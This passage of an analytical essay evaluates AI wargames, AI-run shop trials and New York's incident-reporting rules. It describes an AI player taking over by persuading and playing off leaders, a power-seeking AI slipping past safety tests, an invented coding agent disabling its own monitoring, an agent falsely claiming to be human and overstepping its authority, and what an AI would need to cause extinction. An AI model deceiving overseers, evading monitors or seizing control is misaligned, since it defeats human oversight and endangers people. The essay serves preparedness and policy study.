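Foresight doesn't guarantee a good response, either. In July 2004, FEMA played a game about a catastrophic hurricane in Louisiana. Perla and McGrady observe that it did not seem to help the agency when Hurricane Katrina hit in August 2005.

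A fair test of how well wargames predict events would include every game in a series. Before the war or disaster happened, someone would write down what each game implied and how confident its designers were, and later count both the hits and the misses. Friedman comes closer to this than most, because he went through all the surviving games of the senior course instead of a few famous ones. But he already knew how the war had gone when he compared the games with it.

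### Playing the same game many times

Designers who accept a simpler game can get better evidence about how people make decisions. In an experimental wargame, many groups play the same short scenario, and the designer randomly assigns each group to one of two versions that differ in a single condition. Lin-Greenberg used this approach in games about downed aircraft, and groups that lost a drone responded less forcefully than groups that lost a manned aircraft.

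How much a wargame result shows depends heavily on how many groups played. Suppose twenty groups of officers play the commander at Hallow. Ten are told that enemy shells have closed the bridge, and ten that it has broken down. Seven of the groups told about the shelling commit their reserve early, against three of the others. If the shelling made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 18 per cent of the time. With twenty groups in each version and the same proportions, the figure falls to about 3 per cent, but that takes 240 officers at six to a group. The designer has to count groups rather than officers, because the six officers in a group reach one decision together.

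An experiment of this kind measures the effect of the shelling better than it measures how often real commanders would commit their reserve. If the players are too bold because nobody can die, they are too bold in both versions, so much of the error may cancel out when the designer compares the two, but it remains in the figure of seven in ten.

Counting similar findings across different games can mislead. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave more weight to a finding the more often it came up. Its records were mostly experts' comments, and the same senior experts attended game after game, so one person's opinion could look like a pattern. Counting similar events can mislead too. In Rubel's illustration, a type of small warship sinks in two games, but in one of them the umpires sank it only to see how the staff would handle the reports.

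### Experts and other players

Experienced commanders are scarce, so experimenters often want to use students instead. Whether they can depends on the claim they are testing. Suppose students at Hallow commit the reserve early in eight groups out of ten under fire and five out of ten otherwise, while generals do so in five out of ten under fire and two out of ten otherwise. The students commit it early more often, but shelling raises the rate by three groups in ten for both. An experimenter who wanted to measure only that increase could have used students. The only way to find out whether shelling affects students and generals equally is to have both play the same game.

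Less formal evidence suggests that expertise helps most with familiar problems. Friedman thinks that officers between the wars could probably judge new versions of ships and guns they had used for years better from experience than from games. Their experience prepared them much less well to judge aircraft, which were changing quickly. Rubel says that a test of a doctrine is worthless if the main players don't understand it.

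Expertise can also narrow what players consider. Perla and McGrady warn that even expert Red teams are limited by their own view of the world. It therefore makes sense to use both experts and outsiders to find faults in a plan, because a fault is just as real if a novice finds it. But a game can support a claim about how generals would decide only if the players are generals, or if there is good evidence that the substitutes decide as generals do.

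### Matching the evidence to the claim

Rubel takes his idea of validity partly from computer modelling, where a model is valid if it is accurate enough for its intended use. A game can therefore be valid for one claim and not for another. Like Weuve and colleagues, he thinks analysts should treat the record as history, and trace each event back to the decisions and rulings that caused it before judging the players' choices. NATO is similarly cautious and treats results as data points.

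| Claim | What one game can contribute | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A step is impossible as written | A reason to do the calculation | Checked figures for time, capacity and distance |
| A problem exists | An example of it | Confirmation from real orders, stocks or laws that the game didn't create it |
| People would decide in a certain way | A possible decision and the reasons for it | Many groups, random assignment, and players who decide like the real ones |
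| An outcome is likely | One way it could happen | Tested rules, many plays, estimates of how likely each scenario is, and a record of earlier forecasts that includes the misses |

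## Wargames about advanced AI

Many events called AI wargames are tabletop exercises, because no opposing player is free to win. They can still reveal a missing plan or an order that nobody has the authority to give. They provide much weaker evidence about whether people would stay in control of advanced AI, partly because the organisers have to decide what a system more capable than themselves could do.

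### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND runs the largest published series of wargames about advanced AI. It has held hundreds, according to *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, its page on the centre that organises them. The games are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many people define as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. The organisers rehearse crises because they expect governments to make most of their AGI policy during them.

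In the usual format, ten to sixteen people play the principals committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, for two hours. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they discuss what the president should do. Then they receive a second briefing, in which the crisis has usually got worse. The organisers write the scenario in advance, so no umpire works out what the players' decisions would have achieved.

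*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four wargame runs that began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and are taking over factories.

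The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks before it spread further. The United States could hardly do both, so players wanted a faster way to identify an attacker and a private channel to Beijing set up before the crisis. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres.

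Players naturally wanted to know who had attacked, because the organisers had withheld that information. The scenario also explains much of their pessimism about fighting the rogue agents. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. The conflict between the two responses is more informative, because it would arise in any attack that might have come from either China or an uncontrolled AI.

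The players also found practical gaps. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They did not know which machines were vulnerable, and many of the robots might come from foreign manufacturers. Two groups discussed asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves, but disagreed about it because people might smash equipment needed for the recovery.

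In the second turn, all four groups recommended working closely with companies and foreign governments. Players in only one group pointed out that the rogue agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks, so ordinary calls and messages would be unreliable. The other three groups' plans skipped over how they would communicate. A government can follow up this finding, even if it doubts the rest of the scenario, by listing the companies it would need to reach and checking which it could contact without public networks.

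The four groups were quite different:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government at these levels, and 11 of those were in the last run. Smith and colleagues mostly report how many groups raised a point, without separating officials from analysts. This hardly matters for the telephone problem, which is real whoever noticed it, but it matters more if someone cites the runs as evidence of how a president's advisers would behave.

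Smith and colleagues call their findings an initial view. In future runs, they may give players a fast way to identify the attacker, or better-protected infrastructure, and test whether either helps. This would be an improvement, because players who ask for a capability during a crisis don't have to pay for it, and in the first four runs they never found out whether it would have worked.

### Two Moonshots and the later reports

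Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs of a different crisis scenario. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead wanted an aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about AGI's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Like a key assumptions check, the six runs showed which belief the advice depended on. They gave no evidence about which group was right, because the exercise ended before anyone saw what AGI did.

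The players also had to judge whether the company's claim was correct, since a company asking for public money has a reason to exaggerate. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

When this first report came out, Girven, one of RAND's organisers, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per two-hour session. He gives the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", which is sensible for such a short discussion. He also hopes the sessions will provide empirical evidence on how people reason about AGI, but that would need a stricter design. The organisers of the Robot Insurgency runs made small changes to the scenario as they went along, and the groups differed so much that comparisons between runs would be hard to interpret.

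*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten later exercises in the series, with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better surveillance to detect outbreaks early, which would be useful even if AI never designed a virus.

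*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job too fast for existing safety nets to cope. The speed of the job losses comes from the scenario, so 26 games are no better evidence for it than one. A government could check whether its safety nets would cope by comparing the number of benefit claims its offices can process in a week with the number that the scenario implies.

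RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, used the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that fifteen to twenty senior officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had funded and publicly backed FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and run, so the government could no longer limit the damage by pressuring one company.

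The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because no one had agreed on a threshold beforehand. The engineers at Hallow had the same difficulty with an order to start once the far bank was "secure". The officials also could not reliably assess the model themselves, so they had to depend on what its developer told them. They were reluctant to act against the developer because that meant admitting the government had backed the wrong company. Planners can easily miss this last problem if they write only that the authorities will restrict a dangerous model.

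### Intelligence Rising

Players have more freedom in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about a race to build powerful AI. Usually, four teams play technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. By 2024 the facilitators had run 43 games over four years, totaling almost 200 hours.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) summarises the lessons the developers drew. The companies generally ended up racing each other. They emphasised safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI, which increasingly worried the developers. The developers also expected misinformation, bias and other harms to appear well before very powerful AI.

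Some of the racing comes from the set-up, because people playing rival companies tend to compete. The difference between what companies told governments and what they did is more interesting, because probably nobody assigned it to the players. Real executives, though, have lawyers, regulators and employees who might object, and far more money at stake.

These lessons are the impressions of the people who ran the games. They left the question of how the game affected its players to a separate evaluation. They also found that games could take very different paths, so none of those paths is a forecast. The designers had earlier argued for role-play partly because of its forecasting record in fields such as business and politics. People in those fields can compare the role-play with what happened next, but nobody can yet do that for a race that ends in AI far more capable than people. It would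 help to know in how many of the 43 games the companies did not race, and what those players did differently.

### The AI Futures Project's exercises

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) draws on wargames for its detailed scenario, with two endings, of how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, ran about 25 tabletop exercises during the writing and has continued to run them since. In these exercises, the person playing the AI draws its goals at random from a set that includes harmless goals, dangerous ones and mixtures of the two.

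One participant has described two of the games. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one, the other human players behaved roughly as people expect them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

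The participant attributes this outcome to China having little to bargain with. The United States had more computing power and more allies. It could refuse a deal and still expect to win the race, if it accepted some risk of an AI takeover. China could not get support from trading partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. In the first game, China had been happy to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the benefits.

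This is a plausible account of bargaining power, and an analyst can examine it without playing again. But two games are weak evidence for a comparison between governments. The AI player may have drawn more dangerous goals in the second game, and another team might have played China better. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, thought that China could have been more aggressive. The organisers agreed that China's position was difficult, but wanted to try again with a team that pushed for a deal early. China had little time because the game started only about nine months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). The organisers could isolate the effect of the government by playing several games of each kind with the same goals for the AI.

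The humans' easy win is also limited evidence for a pause, since the scenario supplied a government that wanted one and could negotiate it. The game gives some support to the idea that a pause could work if leaders wanted it, but almost none to the idea that they will want it. In July 2026 the project recommended a similar course in *AI 2040*, a scenario where the world delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* lists tabletop exercises among its sources, and Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe it in their announcement as a recommendation and explicitly not a prediction.

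The second game also produced several complications that someone writing a single story might not think of:

- **Chip supply.** Missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power with them, which suddenly made Taiwan's chip factories more important. If a month's production equals 3 per cent of the world's stock of chips and an attack destroys 80 per cent of the stock, the same month's production equals 15 per cent of what is left.
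- **Control of the computers.** During a power struggle inside an American AI company, it mattered who was physically at the computers and could write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work. The AIs wanted to follow OpenAI's published rules for its models, which the players took to put human rights first and the system prompt second.
- **Safety tests.** The AI sought power but kept to some ethical limits. The American companies tested mainly for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would never have committed, so they did not discover that it was dangerous.

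A planner can use these without believing the game's outcome. For example, a company can check today who can change its models' system prompts, and whether one person could do it alone.

A reader of the participant's account objected that the game had too few AIs. Copies of the same model can pursue different goals if they have different instructions, so the reader expected thousands or millions of separate AIs. The organisers replied that most of these AIs would have little influence. In their game, the five largest factions controlled around 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. This is a good reason to simplify the game if computing power really is that concentrated. The organisers conceded that the public's own AIs could have made a difference if there had been a pause.

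### Exercises by armed forces and AI companies

The US Army has tested a narrower problem, AI-enabled cyberattacks, with people who would have to deal with them. Breaking Defense reports that executives from 14 technology companies joined US Cyber Command in AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, set during an Indo-Pacific crisis in 2027. An adversary used AI to attack the Army's networks repeatedly, adapting to each defence arguably faster than human defenders could respond. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether the amount of human involvement should depend on the situation, with more risk acceptable in a conflict than in peacetime. The Army can settle that question in advance by listing which countermeasures a computer may take without human approval and who may extend the list.

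AI companies hold exercises too, but rarely publish them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Much of the planning concerned the political reaction, and focused mainly on educating members of Congress before they wrote new laws. OpenAI replied that its teams discuss a range of scenarios to prepare for them and do not treat any as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

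An exercise about the political reaction could help a company deal with Congress, but it would not test whether its engineers could stop the attack. A company that says it has rehearsed for a catastrophe should therefore specify whether it practised the political response, the technical response, or both.

Lawson (*The Day After 2*, 2026) regards such exercises largely as persuasive fiction that companies use to influence lawmakers. He traces the format to RAND's "The Day After" games of the early 1990s, which shared their name with a 1983 television film about nuclear war. In the scenario of a 1996 RAND study, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson points out that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses in the war that began in 2026.

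One scenario that did not come true proves little about the method, particularly if it was meant to help people prepare. Lawson accepts that contingency planning is worthwhile, but he is right that a worrying exercise is not evidence of a threat, however senior the players. Curi's own example of damage from AI is a hacker who reportedly used AI tools to help steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. That is a serious crime, but far less damaging than cutting off a country's power.

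It is hard to name a law, budget or government plan that changed because of any of these exercises. Their clearest influence is on the AI Futures Project's own scenarios. The lack of policy changes may partly be a matter of time, since the United States took nine years after Nifty Nugget to set up Transportation Command. RAND's lists at least make it possible to check later whether the European governments have agreed on crisis thresholds or whether Washington has telephones that would work.

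### Playing an opponent more capable than the umpire

In an ordinary wargame, a good Red player needs to understand the enemy and reason roughly as well as the enemy does. Nobody can do that for an AI far more capable than any person, and organisers have worked around this problem in different ways.

In the Robot Insurgency runs, nobody plays the AI. The organisers decide beforehand what it has done, and it never communicates. This avoids bad acting, but the AI also can't respond to the players, so the exercise could not show what it would do next if a group found an excellent way to contain it.

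A current AI system can play the opponent instead. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent played China in a cyber conflict. It began by disrupting the commercial shipping and transport firms on which the US military relies. While the American side was defending many targets, the agent switched to attacking the data behind undefended software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo. A scripted opponent could not have adapted like this. But the agent was playing a government, and a game with today's AI is little evidence of what a much more capable system would do.

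When a person plays the AI, the organisers can compensate for the player's limits by allowing extra time, a larger team, a view of the other side's plans or the chance to take moves back. Suppose Red at Hallow has three different ways to attack the bridge, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of success. If Red may try all three and keep the best result, its chance of success rises to about 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). This is a fair imitation of an opponent who can tell in advance which attack will work, but it doesn't give the player a fourth attack they haven't thought of.

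The umpire has a related difficulty in judging the AI's moves, although checking a move is sometimes much easier than inventing it. A chess beginner can confirm that a position is checkmate even if they couldn't have found the moves that led there. An umpire can check a claim that an AI builds ten thousand robots in a month by asking about factories, parts and electricity, but has no similar way to check a claim that the AI persuades a president to do something.

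After the AI Futures game with the cautious Chinese government, the participant concluded that an AI could effectively take over by persuasion fairly early, while it was very persuasive but not yet superhuman. Leaders in the game relied on AI advisers, and the AIs exploited conflicts between the leaders. But the participant doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game. Because so much depends on how persuasive the AIs are, the organisers should vary this assumption, for instance by replaying the game with leaders who refuse every second request from an AI.

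A victory for the AI player is stronger evidence than a defeat. If a person playing the AI wins with steps that the umpires have checked, a more capable system could probably win too, unless the human side defended itself worse than real institutions would. If the human side wins, a better opponent might have found a way to win that the AI player missed. But the AI's victory means very little if the umpires let a crucial step succeed only because the AI was supposed to be superintelligent. Umpires can expose such cases by keeping the record of assumptions that Rubel recommends.

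## Testing a plan for deploying AI

A company can test its plan for deploying an AI system more directly than a government can test its response to an AI crisis, because the company can start small and watch what happens. Since 2025, Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, has let AI agents run vending machines, a shop and a café with real money.

### An AI shopkeeper in an office

In the first of these trials, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent's instructions, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces in part, were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers and not to let its balance fall below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the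 staff's messaging service. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

Claudius found suppliers quickly and reordered when stock ran low, but it lost money in ways that were not apparent from its instructions. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Staff began ordering metal cubes, partly as a joke, and Claudius sold them for less than they cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

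It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. With a quarter off nearly every sale, a shop has to mark up its goods by a third to break even. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius announced it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Around 1 April 2025 it also claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never found out what had triggered this.

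The second phase went much better, according to Anthropic's follow-up report, also called *Project Vend* (2025). The company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave Claudius customer records, a web browser and a display of what it had paid for each item. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business spread to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic.

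It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions and kept adjusting the set-up. The customers had grown tired of haggling as well. Running the old model with the new tools for a few weeks would have helped separate these causes.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it was exposed to many of the same failures, like a ferry within range of the same guns as the bridge. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for a large delivery of onions in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also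 tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven AI-run vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The next businesses were larger. An agent named Luna has run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, since 10 April 2026. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the founders of Andon Labs provided $100,000 and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The money would last about 13 months if it were spent only on rent.

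Luna had trouble with staff schedules and kept ordering candles. In Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, written after 13 days, the agent lists suppliers who stopped replying, broken tools and cost data that conflicted with the prices it wanted to charge. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that someone first had to remind it of the policy it had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a local reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

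The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 with Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, in charge. Mona had $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. By mid-May it had spent over $16,000 and taken in $5,700. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs employee said this happened because old orders dropped out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once.

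Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes this from Andon Labs' account, along with an order for 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café still made no profit in November. Most days it had fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

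The losses are weak evidence about how AI managers compare with human ones, because nobody ran the same shop or café with a person in charge, and plenty of cafés fail under people. We can learn more from the eggs. A human manager sees on walking into the kitchen that there is no stove, so nobody thinks to put it in the instructions. Anyone who hands a job to an agent has to write down such facts or give the agent a way to find them. Listing the equipment needed for each step would have shown that some was missing before the eggs arrived.

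### Reporting an incident within 72 hours

A company can write out, step by step, what it would do if one of its models became dangerous. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives it a deadline. Developers of frontier models, which the law defines as models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, must report any "critical safety incident" to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

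The bill on the New York State Senate's website lists four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property

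In the fourth kind, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count, and no injury is required.

New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives the developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, or after learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. The safe reading is that the 72 hours begin at the earlier of the two, so a company would not gain time by postponing the meeting where it decides. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report an incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*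 (2026).

The following plan is invented. At 1800 an engineer at an AI company notices a gap in the log that records what an internal coding agent does. The agent may have switched off its own monitoring. The last two columns show when each step ends if the engineer notices the gap on a Monday or on a Friday.

| Step | Who | What they need | Monday start | Friday start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report the gap | Engineer on duty | The log, the incident lead's number | Mon 1900 | Fri 1900 |
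| 2. Stop the agent and copy its records | Security engineer | Authority to halt a research job | Mon 2100 | Fri 2100 |
| 3. Decide whether anyone is in immediate danger | Incident lead | A list of systems the agent could reach | Mon 2300 | Fri 2300 |
| 4. Check whether this was a test | Head of evaluations | The list of tests under way | Tue 1100 | Mon 1100 |
| 5. Work out what the agent did | Two researchers | The copied records | Wed 1300 | Sun 1300 |
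| 6. Judge whether catastrophic risk has increased | Incident lead | Results of steps 4 and 5 | Wed 1700 | Mon 1500 |
| 7. Decide whether to report | Chief safety officer | A one-page summary | Thu 1100 | Mon 1700 |
| 8. Write the report | Lawyer | The date, what happened, why it qualifies, whether the model was in internal use | Thu 1500 | Mon 2100 |
| 9. File it | Lawyer's deputy | Access to the state's reporting system | Thu 1600 | Mon 2200 |

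If the deadline is counted from the first sign, the company meets it with two hours to spare when the gap appears on a Monday and misses it by four hours when the gap appears on a Friday. Section 1422 makes no exception for weekends. Everyone in the plan is on call at the weekend except the head of evaluations, the only person who can open the list of tests. The researchers finish on Sunday at 1300, and then nothing happens for 20 hours until she arrives at work. If a deputy could open the list on Saturday, the company would file on Monday at 1600, again with two hours to spare.

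Counting from the first sign is stricter than the law requires, since a gap in a log may not be enough to support a reasonable belief. But the company can't know beforehand which later moment a regulator would count from.

A dispute about the cause makes this choice more important. Suppose that by 1700 on Saturday the researchers have found commands that the agent seems to have used to turn off its monitoring. One of them suspects a software fault and wants to reproduce it first. The company waits, decides on Wednesday at 1000 that an incident has occurred, and believes it has until the following Saturday. If a regulator later concludes that the facts known on the first Saturday were sufficient, the deadline passed on Tuesday at 1700, 17 hours before the company made its decision.

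The report doesn't have to name a cause, but here the cause determines whether there is anything to report, because a software fault isn't deception. The company could still file a report on Monday with what it knows and an explanation that the cause is uncertain, then amend it later, as the law allows. An unnecessary report would do the company little harm, since New York exempts these reports from its public-records law. Even the slow version would finish almost twelve days before California's deadline, counted from the same Friday evening.

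The plan also depends on some key assumptions:

- **The engineer will recognise the gap as a possible incident.** This is doubtful if the log has harmless gaps every week.
- **The security engineer may stop the agent at night.** The researcher who owns the job might object.
- **The copied records are complete.** They may not be if the agent could edit them.
- **The investigators' tools don't share the agent's faults.** If the researchers use the same model to summarise the records, it may miss what Seymour Cash would have missed.
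- **The deputy can log in to the state's system.** Someone can check this in five minutes.

### Drills, named roles and outside checks

New York requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that describes "in detail" how they handle ten matters, including internal governance, the use of outside assessors and the response to critical safety incidents. California requires an identical framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The list doesn't mention drills, and it leaves each developer to specify who acts and by when.

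New York's law may even discourage precise promises. A large developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It is much easier to prove that a company missed a weekend drill it had promised to hold every three months than that it failed to maintain "appropriate readiness".

Large developers have to give the state three named contacts and renew the filing every two years, or sooner if something material changes. But the contacts' job is to answer the state's questions, and none of them is required to have the authority to stop a model or file an incident report.

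The rules on outside checks have a similar gap. When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. Even thorough evaluators might examine a model for weeks without asking who can open the list of tests on a Saturday. From 2028 the state office will publish a yearly report on incidents, but the information will be anonymous and combined, so the public won't learn from it which company took four days to report one.

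### How much to rehearse

Rehearsing the invented plan wouldn't take much staff time. The nine people involved could talk it through in two hours, or 18 person-hours in total. Carrying out every step would take 42 person-hours, including 24 for the two researchers, who would otherwise probably be doing safety work. Calling the head of evaluations on a Saturday would take ten minutes and would expose the fault that makes the plan late.

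A more serious objection is that drills can create false confidence. Anthropic's staff spent months trying to trick Claudius, but tried less as the novelty faded. The company then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try both the old set-up and the new one. The reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The older set-up may explain some of these giveaways, but a quiet month in the office had clearly been poor evidence that the agent was hard to fool. People who repeat the same drill with the same colleagues may also get better at the drill without getting better at handling an incident.

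AI systems can also change faster than the plans for them. Claudius ran on three models within a year, while New York requires developers to review their frameworks only once a year. A drill based on how one model misbehaves may be out of date by the next release. Anthropic also says that simulations "only get you so far", which is partly why it used a real shop. A company needs phone numbers, authority to stop a model and access to the state's reporting system whichever model is running, so it can rehearse using them a few times a year and save its small field trials for new models.

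## Testing an account of how AI could take over

A company can rehearse its response to an AI incident, but an AI takeover exists only in written accounts. Many of these rest on the single claim that a sufficiently capable AI with harmful goals would gain control of human affairs. Like the one-sentence plan for Hallow, this claim is too general to check. A planner would divide the takeover into stages and ask, for each stage, what must be true for it to succeed, what the AI needs and how much of it, who would try to stop the AI, and what the AI could do if the stage failed.

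The answers depend on whether the account ends with the AI in lasting control of people who are all still alive or with the AI killing everyone. Killing everyone is a much larger task, and RAND has calculated what it would involve.

### RAND's study of human extinction

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, led the 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count disasters that left survivors.

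Nuclear war did not meet this standard. The nine nuclear powers have just over 12,000 warheads. The team concluded that even if an AI launched them all, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the world's farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, lists three ways AI might bring about a launch: a government could give AI a part in the decision, AI could deceive the people who decide, or it could gain unauthorised control. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

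The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pandemic that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill 99.99994 per cent. The team thought engineered diseases could probably come close to that, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them after most of the people who ran its power stations had died. The team did not rule out extinction by this route, but could not determine whether it was likely.

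The third route was deliberate heating of the planet. People could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles, but industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave nowhere habitable. The study describes this as a true extinction threat that might refute the hypothesis, but says it is unclear what AI would contribute. The AI would have to run chemical production on a huge scale without anyone working out what it was for.

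According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed by any route:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and hide what it is doing
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it

He writes that an AI lacking any of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps by accident. Some of the requirements may also be getting easier to meet. The study assumed that an AI would need human helpers or capable robots to handle pathogens, but RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) reports that models can now operate remotely controlled laboratories from start to finish without human involvement.

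The Sociable calls the study a wargame, but nobody played the defenders, so it is closer to a supply calculation. The study's main weakness is that it mostly judges the routes one at a time. The team acknowledges that an attacker might combine them, in which case a disease would not need to kill 99 per cent of people if weapons followed. They also acknowledge that a small surviving population might not withstand the next natural disaster. The finding that nuclear weapons could not kill everyone by themselves is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

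### Taking control without killing everyone

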